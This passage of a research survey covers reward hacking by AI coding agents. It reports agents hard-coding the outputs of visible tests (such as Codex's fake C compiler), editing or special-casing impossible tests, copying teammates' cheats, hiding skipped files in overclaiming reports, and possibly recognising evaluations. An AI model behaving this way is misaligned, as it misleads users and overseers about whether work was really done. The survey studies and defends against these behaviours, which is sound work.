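*Arctic-SWE* (2026) found a larger benefit from stronger tests. It trained models on two versions of the same 4,889 tasks that differed only in their tests. The model trained with the stronger tests scored higher at every comparison and reached 59.1 after 200 training steps, while the other had not exceeded 55.5 after 350. The benefit may have been larger because *Arctic-SWE* strengthened the tests for every task, while Zhang and colleagues did so for 143 of 512. But the *Arctic-SWE* result comes from single training runs, so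 some of the difference between the two studies could be due to chance.

In Zhang's own experiment, much smaller models learned to write short Python functions. One group earned rewards for passing about three tests per task, and the other for passing about a hundred. About half of the programs that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones contained real bugs. After 400 steps, however, the two groups' scores on new tasks differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The share of false passes did not grow during training, and the untrained models had already made the same mistakes. The weak tests seem to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the models to look for new ways to pass.

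That can change when the training tasks are easy to cheat on. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Claude model on 80 sets of tasks that Anthropic knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat on them, and in simulations it committed far more serious misconduct to get a high score.

### Thirty programs with two sets of tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible tests can overstate what an agent has built. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, whose reference version has about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000.

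For each task, the agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests check combinations of the same features. In the database task, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows. A hidden test might join two tables, group the result and then filter the groups. According to the specification, users will combine features. A reference program passes both sets of tests.

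The benchmark subtracts the hidden score from the visible score, so a program that passes all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones has a gap of 65 percentage points.

The researchers tested Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent, which they ran with several models. An outer program repeatedly prompted each agent to improve its code, using the visible score as a guide. All the agents had visible scores near the maximum, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the outer program chose which version to improve.

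To study the worst cases, Zhao and colleagues looked at the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. It grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

More rounds of improvement did not remove the gap, and the largest gaps often grew. In an earlier experiment by the same group, agents tried to speed up GPU code. The gap between their success on the visible speed test and in a realistic workload also widened, from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

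The clearest case of cheating came when Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It produced a 2,900-line program that stored the outputs for the visible tests and could not compile anything else. The program scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The outer program compared only visible scores, so it kept the stored answers instead of the real compiler.

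### Can a gap show that an agent cheated?

Zhao and colleagues call the difference a "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. They argue that the hidden tests add no new requirements, so any gap shows that the agent has gamed the visible tests.

But an agent can also fail the hidden tests because it can't do the task. Joining tables and grouping rows in one query is harder than doing either alone, so an agent that tries its best could pass the simple tests and fail the ones that combine both operations.

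Much of the benchmark's own evidence supports lack of ability as the cause. The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had written each feature separately and the features did not work together. Weaker models also had larger gaps.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues showed the agents tests of combined features, which should have closed the gap if the agents had only lacked a reason to make the features work together. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. The database result is also uncertain because that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one accounts for about nine points.

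SpecBench also includes a C compiler that could not have been built to game its visible tests. Anthropic had built it with Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision, using tests other than SpecBench's. The compiler scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Most of the failures occurred because it accepted invalid programs, and the tests used to develop it contained only valid ones.

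*Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking. Confirming it requires reading the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model reading the code was very good at recognising clear cases of cheating, and that hidden tests added little to its accuracy.

SpecBench's gap is therefore a poor measure of how often agents cheat, but it is useful for measuring how much the visible score would mislead a user. A database whose features don't work together is no use to them, whether or not the agent cheated.

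### Tests that contradict the task

One way to separate cheating from inability is to give the agent a test that no correct program can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this by altering the tests of existing benchmarks. One version changes a single expected value to contradict the task. The other adds an assertion that conflicts with an existing one, so that the same call would have to give two different results.

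The agents could see and edit the tests. The researchers told them to follow the written task, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An honest agent would score zero, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with conflicting assertions, but only 2.9% of the altered programming-contest problems. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including special-casing. These models date from 2025, so these rates don't describe current ones.

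A pass in this experiment proves that the agent broke the specification, but not that it meant to. Agents often have to learn requirements from tests, and real tests contain details that the task leaves out. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 followed a faulty test and said it was preserving compatibility with older code. The researchers could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

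Such explanations also made cheating hard to detect. Language models that reviewed the agents' work caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems, but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

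A user's choice of model can therefore greatly affect how much a pass means. But the rates come from scenarios built to tempt an agent, and most ordinary tasks may tempt it less. A low rate may also be partly due to a model recognising that it is being evaluated. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was under evaluation.

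Even a low rate of cheating can matter. Gray Swan, whose report TechRadar quotes in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If an agent cheats at 0.8% of its opportunities, and those opportunities are independent, the probability that it cheats at least once in 100 opportunities is 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. At a rate of 4.1%, the probability is over 98%.

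Gray Swan also says that models often learn to cheat in training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Zhao and colleagues report that additional reinforcement learning raised the cheating rate on this benchmark from 0.6% to 13.9%.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, that tested whether this spreads cheating. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, and each had one wrong expected value. The instructions forbade special-casing and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as written. Most experiments used GPT-5.6-luna.

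When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with no earlier work to read cheated. The sentence only described how the checks worked, but it led many agents to break an explicit rule in order to pass them.

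Seeing another agent cheat had a larger effect. The teams kept a shared record of submitted code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat by a teammate, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated.

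The agents probably copied cheats both because they took acceptance as permission and because the record showed them code that worked. Marking the same cheat as accepted made them much more likely to copy it, which supports the first explanation. Many also copied cheats marked as rejected, which supports the second.

Vaid planted one agent that always cheated in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating didn't always last.

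A warning from an honest agent worked well if it came early. When a team's record showed one cheater and didn't label the cheat as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In another experiment, where agents also saw a warning, 82% cheated if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

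Models also differed. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6-terra in 58%, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

These tasks were unusual because honest work could never pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results show how cheating can spread once it starts, but not how often it starts in real projects. A project could still face the same problem if its automatic tests accept a special-cased solution and other agents later read that code.

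### Reports that claim more than the agent did

A user often sees only the agent's final message. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., September 2026) examines how closely such messages match what agents did. It reports results for 12 models on five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or deciding whether a payments program was ready for release. In each task, the agent had to review a set of files that contained planted defects.

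The researchers checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the final report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

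| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and said so | 152 | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

In these tasks, a report that mentioned no gap was more likely to come from an incomplete review than from a complete one. Most of each model's incomplete reviews were misleading, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents covered more files when they had to share the work with other agents, but 83–100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

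Smyth and colleagues measured claims about reading files. They didn't measure similar claims about testing, such as an agent writing "I checked all the edge cases" after running one test. They designed the tasks to be demanding after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so agents probably overclaim less often in everyday work.

Training may be part of the cause. A grader that sees only the final report may score a confident claim of success higher than an admission that the work is incomplete. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed such graders for false claims by its model o3, and later trained models to admit failure on tasks they couldn't do. The newer GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs.

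The latest models may not be better at this. thezvi quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to describe their work without mentioning obstacles they knew about. Users should therefore check whether the tests passed by reading the test command's output or rerunning the command, rather than relying on the agent's summary.

### Hidden tests, protected files and clear instructions

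Zhong and colleagues also tested ways to reduce cheating. Hiding the tests cut the pass rate on the impossible SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero, since agents couldn't fit their code to tests they couldn't see. But agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, because they had lost useful feedback.

Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored most of that performance. It worked best with Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests. Agents could still special-case the tests, because that requires only knowing the expected outputs.

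Clearer instructions sometimes had a large effect. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop if a test contradicted the task and not to force the code to pass. In a separate experiment, the agent could end the task by flagging it for a person. The table shows what share of the impossible tasks with conflicting assertions each model passed.

| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
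| Stricter prompt | GPT-5, contest problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag the task | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the task | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The stricter prompt reduced cheating much less on the larger SWE-bench tasks. The option to flag a task worked better there for the OpenAI models but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Letting agents submit repeatedly raised their average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, though it also raised the share of ordinary tasks they solved from 80% to 83%.

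Instructions against cheating have not always reduced it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites 2025 tests in which METR asked a model to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The model cheated in 95% of attempts with this request and 80% without it. An instruction not to cheat worked better on a later model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It reduced the model's cheating rate on impossible coding tasks from 37.5% to 20.0%, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own evaluation. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the rate fell only from 45.0% to 37.5%.

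Telling agents that a particular test is wrong can also help. When Vaid noted in the shared record that the test was faulty, cheating fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6-luna. Vaid recommends that teams mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, though none of the experiments included this step.

These measures make cheating harder or less attractive, but they don't make the tests more thorough. If the log project hid its only test, an agent that wrote `lines[-n:]` in good faith would still pass it.
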